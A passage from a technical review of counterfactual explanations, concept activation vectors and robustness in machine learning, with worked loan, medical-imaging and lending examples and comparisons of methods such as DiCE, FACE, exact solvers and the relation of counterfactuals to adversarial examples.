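| Student | Predicted score | GPA | LSAT | Race | Change that gives a prediction of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.1 | 39.0 | white | LSAT 34.0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.7 | 48.0 | white | LSAT 32.4 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 3.3 | 28.0 | black | LSAT 33.5 and race white |
| 4 | −0.83 | 2.4 | 28.5 | black | LSAT 35.8 and race white |
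| 5 | −0.57 | 2.7 | 18.3 | white | LSAT 34.9 |

The first two students already had above-average predictions, so their counterfactuals describe how to do worse. The squared prediction term penalises a score above the target as much as one below it. That suits the question the researchers asked, but not someone who needs to reach a threshold and has no reason to avoid exceeding it.

The second network predicted the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. Wachter and colleagues searched for values that would give a risk score of 0.5, keeping each variable within the range of the training data. For one woman, the counterfactual was a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, and for another it was 169.5. A third would have needed a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. All three counterfactuals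 had a score of 0.51. The penalty would produce this kind of shortfall if the women's original scores were above 0.5.

These counterfactuals change few variables, but they describe the model and are not medical advice. The method treats the variables as independent, but a treatment that altered a patient's insulin would probably alter her glucose too. Wachter and colleagues accept this limitation because an accurate causal model is hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson.

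### Several counterfactuals at once

An applicant who can't raise her income to £45,000 might still manage one of the alternatives. Random restarts sometimes produce several counterfactuals, but many may be near-duplicates. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together and rewards differences between them:

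$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{loss}\big(f(c_i), y'\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant $\det(K)$ equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. It is 0 when they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. DiCE averages the MAD-scaled differences over numerical features, whereas Wachter and colleagues add them. With MADs of 10 and 1, the two loan counterfactuals are therefore a distance of 1 apart, and the determinant is 0.75.

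DiCE also uses a different prediction term, the hinge loss. For an approval, it is $\max(0, 1 - \text{logit})$, which is zero whenever the logit is at least 1. A logit of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.73, so the counterfactual can end up some way inside the approval region. If the loan score were a logit and only income changed, the penalty would reach zero at an income of 55, not 45. The applicant would gain a safety margin but could be told to earn more than she needs for approval.

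Mothilal and colleagues run gradient descent from random starting points for at most 5,000 steps. They then try to reduce the number of changed features in each counterfactual by restoring those that changed only slightly, as long as the decision stays flipped. They note that the search may not find a valid result for every counterfactual $c_i$. In their tests on bail, income and credit data, nearly all the counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten. On the bail data, random restarts alone produced mostly duplicates or invalid results when ten were requested. Diversity increased the distance from the original input, so a DiCE set need not include the nearest counterfactual.

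The success rate also varies with the data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on two credit datasets, but on hospital-triage data the five reported averages ranged from 68% to 99%. A hospital can't assume that the rates from credit data apply to its own model.

DiCE is still a common baseline. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) compares against it but notes that such methods assume a fixed, trained model. The newer systems in that paper predict from labelled examples supplied with the query, so changing the examples can move the decision boundary.

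### Permitted actions and proof

For a 22-year-old single woman whose predicted income was below $50,000, one counterfactual from DiCE was a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. This counterfactual is valid and may expose bias in the model, but she can't act on it. DiCE users can avoid such results by listing the features that may change and setting a range for each.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, make these restrictions part of the problem. They define a set $A(x)$ of actions open to a person with features $x$ and look for the cheapest one that changes the decision from −1 to +1:

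$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1$$

Immutable features must keep their original values. Some other features can change in only one direction, as when someone gains a doctorate but can't lose it. Whole-number features, such as the number of missed payments, must remain whole numbers.

For a linear model, such as the loan score, finding the minimal change is an integer program. The analyst lists the permitted values of each feature and assigns a penalty for moving to each one. A solver then picks one value per feature so that the score reaches the threshold with the lowest total penalty. It can skip a group of combinations once it proves that none of them beats the best solution found so far.

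The solver returns either the smallest permitted change that would get the applicant approved or a proof that no such change exists. Gradient descent can't provide that proof. If the missed payment stays on the applicant's record and she can raise her income to at most 40, her best possible score is 4 − 1 − 3.5 = −0.5, so she has no recourse under this model. Ustun and colleagues report that their solver took less than 0.1 seconds per person on credit data.

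The proof is reliable only if the action set accurately describes what the applicant can change. If the analyst sets the income limit at 40 when she could really reach 50, the solver's proof will be valid under that limit but wrong about her prospects. Ustun and colleagues therefore prefer loose limits, and expect the cost function to assign high values to unrealistic changes.

"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" also measures cost by percentiles instead of median absolute deviations (MADs). One of its cost functions assigns a higher cost to the same percentile gain when a person starts from a higher percentile. Moving from the 90th to the 95th income percentile has a cost of about 0.69, compared with 0.11 for moving from the 50th to the 55th. This seems to reflect real effort better than the MAD does, although it still assumes by default that a percentile is equally hard to gain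 in every feature.

The solver can also list alternatives if the analyst forbids each combination of features it finds and solves again. For example, one person in a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers could have obtained credit with a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, or with a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one. If the analyst continues until no solution remains, the list contains every combination of permitted features that can flip the decision, with the smallest change that works for each. If Bob had used this procedure on a linear model, with gender among the features allowed to change, an auditor could have rerun it and seen what he left out.

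### Exact search beyond linear models

Ustun and colleagues suggest approximating a non-linear model with a linear one near the applicant, but acknowledge that the proof then no longer holds. Other researchers keep the proof by giving the solver the full model.

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) translates the model and the distance into logical formulas. A solver can then determine whether any counterfactual lies within a given distance. In the loan example with MADs of 10 and 1, the solver finds a counterfactual within a distance of 2, none within 1, one within 1.5 and none within 1.25. The nearest counterfactual is therefore more than 1.25 and at most 1.5 away. Each further query halves this range, so the analyst can get as close to the true minimum as desired.

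Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, use mixed-integer programming, which combines whole-number and continuous variables, to find provably nearest counterfactuals for neural networks. This is possible because a common type of network unit outputs either zero or its input unchanged. A yes-or-no variable can record which applies for each unit, and the network is linear once these variables are fixed. On income, bail and credit data, Mohammadi and colleagues found a counterfactual for every person, in times comparable to gradient methods.

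That result may not extend to much larger networks. The law-school network has only forty hidden units, but these already allow about a trillion on-off patterns. A solver can rule out most of them, but image networks have far more units. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still classes deep networks and large tree ensembles as computationally challenging.

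Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, suit exact search fairly well. Each tree only compares features with fixed thresholds, so the solver can treat all values between two neighbouring thresholds alike. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) formulates the search using constraint programming, a technique for problems in which each variable has a limited list of values, and compares this formulation with three other exact approaches on ten datasets. The paper describes constraint programming as the most versatile option overall, although a solver based on logical clauses does better when each tree's output counts as one whole vote.

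### Search without gradients

An analyst who can only query the model has to search by trial and error. Growing Spheres, one of the methods Domnich reviews, samples points inside a sphere around the original input and enlarges or shrinks the sphere until it finds a close counterfactual. CFNOW, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes, first finds any counterfactual and then improves it. It accepts tables, images and text.

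Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates, combine and randomly alter the better ones, and repeat the process over many generations. Kinjo (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, uses the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II to find changes that work well for several models at once. Constraints can hold chosen features fixed, and the search returns a range of trade-offs for a person to choose from. Kinjo states that the search is heuristic, is not guaranteed to find the best trade-offs, and takes a lot of computation.

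All of these methods can check whether a counterfactual is valid with one more query to the model, but none can show that no closer counterfactual exists.

### Paths through real data

The nearest counterfactual may describe a person unlike anyone in the data. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a life insurer that tells a severely disabled applicant to do more sport. It also notes that models tend to be less reliable where data are scarce. A loan applicant who followed such a counterfactual might be approved and then default.

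Their method, FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), considers only people already in the data. It treats each record as a point in a network and links the points that are close together. In the version they tested, the cost of a link between records $x_i$ and $x_j$ depends on its length and on $\hat{p}$, the estimated density of the data at its midpoint:

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

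A step of length 2 across a region with a density of 0.01 has a weight of 2 × 4.6 = 9.2. Three steps of length 1 through a region with a density of 0.3 have a total weight of 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, so the longer route has the lower weight. The analyst removes links that represent impossible changes, such as a change of sex, and sets a minimum density and a minimum model confidence for the destination. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, then finds the path with the lowest total weight to any record that meets both minimums.

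FACE guarantees that the path has the lowest total weight in the network and ends at a real record with the desired decision. But building the network requires judgements, such as how close two records must be to be linked and how to estimate density. Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual with strict settings. As they relaxed the settings, they found a good one and then a bad one. The path also passes through the records of different people. It shows that people exist at every stage, which is weaker evidence than a record of one person moving from start to finish.

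*Simple Steps to Success* (2023) compares FACE with DiCE for three kinds of model on credit card default data. FACE succeeded in 45% to 54% of cases and DiCE in at least 99%, but DiCE's counterfactuals were much further from the original inputs. Its average path lengths were 20 to 35, compared with 4 to 6 for FACE. A lender that has to give every refused applicant an explanation couldn't rely on FACE alone.

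According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a widely available version of FACE needs memory proportional to the square of the number of records, so 30,000 customers require 900 million entries. It was therefore run on a sample, and a different sample could lead to a different counterfactual.

More recent methods are designed to keep the idea without depending on a single path. Domnich uses diffusion distance, which counts two points as close if many short routes through the data connect them. Her method, CoDiCE, also favours changes in the direction that normally makes the desired outcome more likely, to avoid telling a loan applicant that a co-applicant should earn less. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also builds on FACE, using probability models of how the features depend on one another and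 route-planning algorithms.

### Images

A search over pixels usually finds a change too small or too scattered for anyone to see, which is how researchers construct adversarial examples. Domnich notes that researchers have no agreed definition of an image counterfactual, but that recent methods add a third term to the objective:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; L\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda\, D(x', x) + \beta\, R(x')$$

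$L$ penalises the wrong class, $D$ penalises differences from the original image, and $R$, weighted by $\beta$, penalises unrealistic images. Nobody can write a formula for what a real retina looks like, so researchers use generative models, which learn from many images how to produce new ones.

Many generative models turn a short list of numbers, the latent code, into a picture. Instead of altering pixels, the analyst finds the code $z$ that reproduces the original photograph and searches for a nearby code whose picture gets the desired class. With $G$ for the generative model, the search becomes

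$$\arg\min_{z'} \; L\big(f(G(z')), y'\big) + \lambda\, D\big(G(z'), x\big)$$

A small change in the code might add or remove a whole lesion, where a small change in the pixels adds only faint noise.

Variational autoencoders learn to compress images into codes and rebuild them. Nearby codes often produce plausible images, but an unconstrained search can reach codes unlike any in training that produce unrealistic images. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and these are usually sharper. Some GAN methods also convert the altered image back and compare it with the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

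Diffusion models start from a noisy image and remove the noise in many small steps. DiME, a 2022 method that Domnich describes, uses the classifier's gradient at each step to steer the image towards the desired class. The process involves chance, so repeated runs give different counterfactuals. This is useful for producing a diverse set, but an examiner needs the random seed to reproduce a particular image.

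Domnich and her co-workers used a GAN to turn kidney CT scans that a classifier had labelled abnormal into versions labelled normal. The difference between the original and altered scans served as a rough outline of the tumour. A radiologist can use this outline to judge whether the classifier responds to the tumour or to something else.

Running the classifier on the finished picture shows whether the counterfactual is valid. Realism and minimal change are not guaranteed, because they depend on what the generative model has learned and where the search stops. The generative model can also mislead people about the classifier. If laser scars and bleeding usually appeared together in its training images, it may add both when the classifier responds only to the scars. A doctor who compared the two pictures would wrongly conclude that bleeding mattered. To find out which sign affects the classifier,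 an analyst would have to change one at a time.

Conceptual counterfactual explanations, an approach that Domnich reviews, address this by using CAVs to adjust recognisable attributes of an image, such as a texture or an anatomical feature, so that the explanation names the concept that changed. The result then also depends on the CAVs, and a CAV that mixes scars with brightness would mislabel the change.

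## What does each tool show about a network's decision boundary and robustness?

### The linear case

A linear model's score is $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and its decision boundary lies where the score is zero. The score changes fastest in the direction of the weights, and a step of length 1 in that direction changes it by the norm of the weights, $\lVert w \rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The distance to the boundary is therefore

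$$\text{distance} = \frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If the earlier loan model measures income in units of £10,000, its weights are 1 for income and −1 for missed payments, and their norm is about 1.41. The applicant's score is −1.5, and dividing its absolute value by the norm puts her 1.06 units from the boundary. The nearest point on the boundary has an income of £37,500 and a quarter of a missed payment, the same point that squared distance gave before. An analyst who measures distance by adding up absolute changes has to divide by the largest absolute weight instead of the norm. That gives a distance of 1.5 units, and the applicant can reach the boundary by earning £45,000.

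Concept sensitivity describes the same geometry. If the analyst treats the inputs themselves as the layer, the sensitivity along a CAV $v$ is $w \cdot v$. This is the same for every applicant, so a linear model's TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The sensitivity to income is 1, and dividing the shortfall of 1.5 by it gives the same £15,000 raise. In this model, either tool's result can be calculated from the other's and the score. The sensitivities to income and missed payments are the weights, which are enough, with the score, to calculate the nearest counterfactual. The shift to that counterfactual, (0.75, −0.75), has the same direction as the weights, and its length and the score give their size.

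### A slope and a crossing

A network's gradient changes from point to point, so concept activation vectors and counterfactual explanations are no longer interchangeable. A concept sensitivity measured at one activation doesn't tell the analyst where the decision boundary is.

Let the decision margin be the logit of the desired class minus the highest of the other logits, so that the decision changes when the margin rises above zero. Suppose that moving one image's activation a distance $t$ along a CAV gives

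$$\text{margin}(t) = -0.6 + 0.5 \tanh(0.6\,t)$$

The function tanh rises steadily near zero and then levels off just below 1. At $t = 0$ the slope is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so an analyst who extends it in a straight line will expect the decision to change at $t = 2$.

| $t$ | Straight-line estimate | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.600 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.454 |
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.331 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.183 |
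| 5 | 0.90 | −0.102 |
| 10 | 2.40 | −0.100 |

The estimate is good up to about 0.5 and badly wrong after that. The margin never rises above −0.1, so no amount of this concept changes the decision. An analyst who measured the sensitivity again further along but looked only at its sign would miss the problem, because the slope stays positive everywhere (it is still 0.003 at $t = 5$). If all 200 images of a class behaved like this, and the other logits stayed constant, the TCAV score would be 1.0 even though the concept could not change any of their decisions.

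Sensitivity can also be zero even though a larger change would flip the decision, because many network units output zero until their input passes a threshold. If the margin were $-0.6 + \max(0, t - 1)$, the sensitivity at $t = 0$ would be zero, yet the decision would change at $t = 1.6$.

Kim and colleagues define sensitivity on a single class's logit, so it doesn't account for competition between classes. If stripes raise the zebra logit by 0.3 per unit and the horse logit by 0.4, the sensitivity of "zebra" to stripes is positive, but adding stripes makes the network more likely to choose "horse".

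A counterfactual avoids these errors because someone has run the model on it. But it doesn't show what the model does with inputs on either side of it. A network could approve an applicant at £45,000 and refuse her at £50,000, and the counterfactual at £45,000 would still be valid.

### Upper and lower bounds on robustness

A model's decision is robust at an input if small changes to that input don't alter it. The exact measure is the distance $r$ to the nearest input with a different decision. Any valid counterfactual $x'$ puts a ceiling on it:

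$$r \le d(x, x')$$

Suppose a manufacturer claims that no change smaller than 0.9 can alter a diagnosis. A valid counterfactual at a distance of 0.8 refutes the claim, however crude the search that found it. A heuristic search that finds nothing closer than 0.9 does not prove the claim, because it may have missed a closer counterfactual. Random restarts can lower the upper bound on the smallest change that alters the diagnosis, but they cannot establish a lower bound.

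Formal verification supplies the floor. It uses mathematical proof to establish that no input within a given distance gets a different decision. One simple way is to work out the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Consider a network with one input $u$, currently 0, and a decision that holds as long as this quantity is positive:

$$0.6 - \max(0, 2u) + \max(0, u)$$

For positive $u$ this equals $0.6 - u$, so the true distance to the boundary is 0.6. A verifier that treats the two units separately doesn't account for the fact that they rise together. If $u$ can change by up to 0.3, its bounds allow the first unit to reach 0.6 while the second stays at 0, so it can guarantee the decision only for changes smaller than 0.3. If a heuristic search has found a counterfactual at 0.8, the two results together place the boundary between 0.3 and 0.8. The manufacturer's claim of 0.9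 is therefore false, while the verifier would prove a claim of 0.25. A claim of 0.5 would be true, but neither method could prove or refute it.

Better verifiers narrow the gap between the lower and upper bounds but need more computation. The exact solvers described earlier close it, but only for small enough models. Timo Freiesleben notes in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the computation required by classical verification methods explodes when inputs have many dimensions. An examiner can reasonably ask for a proof for a small lending model, but may have to accept a weaker lower bound, or only an upper bound, for a large image network.

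A lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary holds only for the changes the analyst allowed. For example, a solver's proof that an applicant has no recourse is not evidence of robustness, because changing a feature the analyst held fixed, such as age, might still reverse the decision. An upper bound from a restricted search still holds when all changes are allowed, provided distance is measured the same way. Both bounds cover only changes to the input, and a counterfactual may also stop working if the bank retrains the model.

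Concept sensitivity provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. In the tanh example, the estimate of 2 happens to be a lower bound along that one direction because the slope is steepest at the start. In the threshold example, the same method would estimate an infinite distance, although the boundary is 1.6 units away.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Wachter and colleagues call it "a counterfactual by a different name" because finding either one means looking for a small change to the input that alters the model's output.

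The linear model helps to explain why images are so easy to attack. If each input can change by at most $\eta$, the score can change by at most $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute weights. In the loan model that sum is 2, so reversing a score of −1.5 means changing both inputs by 0.75 units, which is a large change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If each weight is only 0.001, the sum is about 150, and reversing the same score takes a shift of about 0.01 in every input on a scale from 0 to 1, which most people would not notice.

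The fast gradient sign method applies this idea to networks by shifting every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) warn that a search for an image counterfactual can degenerate into this kind of adversarial attack.

The two kinds of search also give similar results on tables of data. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter's method with DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear at the current input, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats this until the decision changes. For a linear model with a target score of $s$ and a weight of $\lambda$ on squared distance, their formula for the step that Wachter's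 method takes simplifies to

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda}\; w$$

With a target of 0 and $\lambda$ close to 0, this is nearly DeepFool's step. Pawelczyk and colleagues say the two coincide at a positive value of $\lambda$, but by their own formula the steps match exactly only in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches 0.

They then ran several methods on income and bail data, ranked the features by how much each method changed them, and compared the rankings. Wachter's method and the gradient-based attacks had average rank correlations above 0.9, where 1 means the same order. So did two methods that search the latent codes of a generative model, one designed for explanation and the other for attack. Correlations between the gradient-based and generative methods were lower, some of them below 0.7. The rankings therefore depended more on how a method searches than on whether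 it was designed to explain the model or fool it. The comparison favoured similar rankings because every feature could change, whereas a lender would normally hold some fixed.

Researchers disagree about what distinguishes a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial attack if the mathematics is the same. Wachter and colleagues pointed to two differences. Attacks tend to spread small changes over many variables, while a useful explanation changes few. The images that attacks produce also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

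In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent. They argue that the difference is whether the inputs mean something to people, as income does and a single pixel does not. According to Freiesleben, they also reject both of Wachter's distinctions, arguing that a badly chosen distance still yields a potential explanation, though a less relevant one, and that adversarial inputs can't all be impossible because attacks work on real objects.

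Freiesleben proposes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual need not be. He imagines a perfect classifier of handwritten digits. The nearest image to a particular 3 that it classifies as a 9 would be a 9 that looks rather like that 3. This image is a counterfactual, but it is classified correctly, so the two concepts can't be identical. He also answers the argument from meaning with the example of a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she has, which is an attack even though the number of pets is a meaningful feature.

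His second, lesser criterion is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an attacker's input only needs to be close enough. Suppose a woman was denied a loan that she would have got with a higher income. An application that changed both her income and her gender would also be approved, but it would wrongly suggest that gender mattered. Applied strictly, this criterion rules out much of what counterfactual software produces, because a heuristic search doesn't guarantee that its result is the closest one.

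Misclassification is the most useful of these criteria for an assessor of medical devices, because an expert can apply it. If the network labels an altered scan "normal" and a radiologist can still see the tumour, the assessor has found a weakness in the network. If the tumour has gone, the altered scan may help to explain the decision. The criterion works less well for loans, because nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant with an income of £45,000 would have repaid, so there is no true label to compare with the model's decision. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask how a decision-maker could tell an attack from an explanation. With lending data, the decision-maker often can't do so from the altered application alone.

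Freiesleben reviews a theory that networks rely on patterns that predict the class well but that people don't perceive. If that is right, a counterfactual that adds invisible noise to a scan may explain the network's output more faithfully than one that removes a lesion.

Counterfactual methods for images try to avoid adversarial results, because people can't learn from them. *CoLa-DCE* (2024), which proposes a method for guiding image changes by concepts, notes that optimizing an image directly requires a robust classifier. Oueslati and colleagues add that robust classifiers are often significantly less accurate. One earlier diffusion method therefore keeps the ordinary classifier and adds a second, robust one to help guide the image changes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) does without the robust classifier.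 Its method attacks the original classifier, restricts the attack to the region that a heatmap marks as important, and uses a diffusion model to make the result realistic.

These precautions make the pictures easier to understand but worse as measures of robustness. A helper classifier may steer the image towards features that it uses but the original network doesn't. If the search rules out invisible changes, the counterfactual may be much further from the starting image than the nearest decision boundary is. A doctor who sees that a whole lesion had to vanish before the diagnosis changed could conclude that the network is stable, although faint noise might also have changed the diagnosis. An assessor testing robustness should also run an unrestricted attack.

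CAVs may help to detect attacks. Kim and colleagues altered a noise image and a photograph of something other than a zebra until a network classified both as zebras, with 100% and 99% confidence. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that an unusual distribution could trigger an alert, but acknowledge that this may not be an adequate defence. They used a single step of a simple attack, and an attacker who knew about the alert could also try to imitate the normal scores.

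### Moving along concepts until the decision changes

An analyst can combine the tools by moving an input along concept directions until the decision changes, which tests directly whether the concepts can change it. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, do this for images that a network has misclassified. They build a bank of CAVs for concepts such as snow, stripes and blurriness, and look for the combination that would correct the mistake. With $b(x)$ for the activation, $t$ for the rest of the network, $c_i$ for the CAVs and $y$ for the correct class, the search is

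$$\min_{w}\; \text{loss}\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2$$

Here $w_i$ is the amount of each concept to add, or to remove if negative. The penalties keep the amounts small and set most of them to zero. Limits on $w_i$ stop the search from adding a concept that the image already contains, or more of a concept than any example showed. In the tanh example, such a search would find no correction, and the analyst would learn that the concept alone can't change the decision.

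To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 networks to recognise five kinds of animal and gave each network a known flaw. In one, for instance, every training picture of a dog contained snow, so the network failed to recognise dogs elsewhere. For each network they took 50 misclassified pictures that lacked the misleading feature and checked whether it came among the top three concepts:

| Method | Share of pictures with the true cause in the top three |
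|---|---|
| Concept sensitivity for the single picture | 0.003 |
| Random choice | 0.02 |
| CoCoX, an earlier concept-based method | 0.73 |
| Full step along one CAV at a time | 0.91 |
| Conceptual counterfactual | 0.95 |

The gap between 0.003 and 0.91 is some evidence, but not proof, that slopes mislead where full steps don't. Abid and colleagues point out that concept sensitivity isn't meant for single images. They also worked in the layer just before the output of ResNet18, where only one linear operation remains before the logits, so a logit changes linearly along a CAV and can't level off as it does in the tanh example. The full step probably does better because it scales each concept by the largest amount seen in its examples and measures the change in probability, which also depends on the competing classes.

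The method gave a similarly clear answer for a network trained to detect a collapsed lung from frontal chest X-rays only. Abid and colleagues tested the method on 150 side views from another hospital that the network had misclassified. For all 150, it identified "lateral view" as the concept whose removal would help most to correct the error. The researchers could anticipate this cause and had included it in the concept bank. When they left the true cause out of a bank, the method returned concepts that resembled it or often occurred with it, which a user could mistake for the cause.

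Another limitation is that there may be no image that produces the altered activation. Moving the dog picture's activation towards snow would correct the network's classification, even if no photograph produces that exact activation. Abid and colleagues made one check on real pixels by gradually turning a picture of a green apple grey. As the network's confidence in the label "apple" fell, the score for "greenness" rose.

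Generating an image from the shifted activation would let a doctor see the change. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, tried this on chest X-rays with an autoencoder. They built CAVs from its compressed codes, shifted each X-ray's code a fixed amount forward or backward along a CAV, and rebuilt the image, for instance with a larger or smaller heart. They used the difference from the original as a map of the disease. They scored each map against boxes marking the disease, dividing the area the map and box share by the total area they cover. The baseline, Latent Shift, also alters the code but follows the gradient of a diagnostic classifier.

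| Finding | Latent Shift | CAV, NIH data | CAV, CheXpert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.219 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 | not tested |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.096 | 0.039 | 0.030 |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 | not tested |

The CAV figures are for averages of several vectors. They beat the baseline only for enlarged hearts with the NIH data, and Maksudov and colleagues say the approach doesn't outperform the baseline. They suspect that the autoencoder rebuilds small features poorly, and that a single direction can't represent nodules, which may appear anywhere in the lung, whereas the heart is always in about the same place.

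Even with better overlap, these images wouldn't be evidence about a diagnostic network's decision boundary, because the CAVs come from the autoencoder, no classifier guides the change, and the step is the same length whether or not it would alter a diagnosis. The images may show what an enlarged heart looks like, but testing whether they are valid counterfactuals would require running the diagnostic network on them.

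Oueslati and colleagues build the classifier into a diffusion model, with a layer whose outputs represent named concepts. A user can switch a concept on or off and see the resulting image. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, they report that their method changes decisions at least as often as competing methods and produces images closer to the originals. It lacks one advantage of CAVs, which can be applied to a network after training. The concept layer has to learn from labelled concepts during training, so a firm can't simply add one to a finished diagnostic network and claim to have explained the old model.

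How often a concept changes decisions is also a broader question than whether one image can cross the boundary. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) measures this frequency with the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that introducing a concept would produce an outcome among inputs that lack both. Suppose 100 retinal photographs show no laser scars and the network puts none of them in grade 4. If adding scars moves 30 of them into grade 4, the probability is 0.3. If a concept behaved on every image as it does in the tanh example, the probability would be 0, even with a TCAV score of 1.0.

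To calculate this figure, the analyst needs a causal model of how the concepts affect one another and a way to turn a changed set of concepts into a new input, not just a set of example pictures. If the causal model is only partly known, Bjøru and colleagues calculate a range instead of a single probability. From a range of 0.1 to 0.6, a validator could at least conclude that the concept can change some decisions, provided the causal model's assumptions hold.

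## How stable and how meaningful is a concept score?

An analyst who repeats a TCAV analysis with new random pictures gets a different concept activation vector and often a different score. Wenkmann and Garreau warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that one run may give 0.7 and the next 0.5, so a concept that seemed to favour the class in the first run seems to have no consistent effect in the second. More data and more runs can reduce this variation, but they don't help if the vector represents something other than the concept on its label. The score can then be perfectly repeatable and still misleading.

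### How quickly the vector settles

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed and study how much the CAV changes from one set of $N$ random examples to the next. Their measure of variability is the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. For the difference of means, the result is easy to derive. The concept average stays the same in every run, and the average of $N$ random activations has $1/N$ of the variance of a single one, so

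$$\text{Var}(v) = \frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)}{N}$$

where $\text{tr}(\Sigma_z)$ is the sum of the variances of the entries in a random activation. Doubling the number of random examples halves the variability.

Logistic regression is harder to analyse because no formula gives its weights directly. The main theorem covers this case:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

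Here $\beta_N$ is the CAV from $N$ random examples and $\beta_\infty$ is the vector it approaches as $N$ grows. The difference between them follows a normal distribution whose variance again shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The theorem requires that random activations lie on every side of the concept average and that extreme activations be rare. It also assumes that the CAV converges to a fixed vector, and proves only how fast it does so.

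The theorem also does not show that $\beta_\infty$ is the concept's true direction. In the earlier brightness example of the tilt that Pahde and colleagues describe, a classifier with unlimited random pictures would still converge to a tilted vector.

The experiments cover photographs, tables, text and models that combine images with text. For each value of $N$ from 10 to 300, Wenkmann and Garreau computed 50 CAVs and measured their variability, and they repeated this ten times. They report that variability falls roughly as $1/N$ throughout. The curves they fitted to the results are less uniform, as these for one layer of ResNet50 show:

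| Estimator | Fitted variability | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The estimators may produce vectors of different lengths, so the relative fall in variance is a better guide than the absolute figures. The variance falls by 95% for the difference of means, 86% for logistic regression and only 37% for the SVM. The theory concerns large $N$, so a constant term in a fit that stops at $N = 300$ doesn't contradict it. But an analyst who uses the SVM shouldn't expect ten times as many random pictures to give a tenth of the variance.

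Concept examples also add variability, and they are usually scarcer than random ones. A concept in Broden, a widely used collection, has about 50 on average. Schnoor and colleagues give a formula for the difference of means in which each set contributes its variance divided by its size. If the two sets are equally spread out, 50 concept pictures contribute six times as much variance as 300 random ones. The analyst can measure this part of the error only by resampling the concept pictures as well, because it doesn't show up in runs that reuse the same 50.

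### Why the score can keep changing

In the earlier four-input example, the CAV was (0.894, 0.447). Suppose that a fresh set of random pictures gives (0.98, 0.20), which is 15 degrees away:

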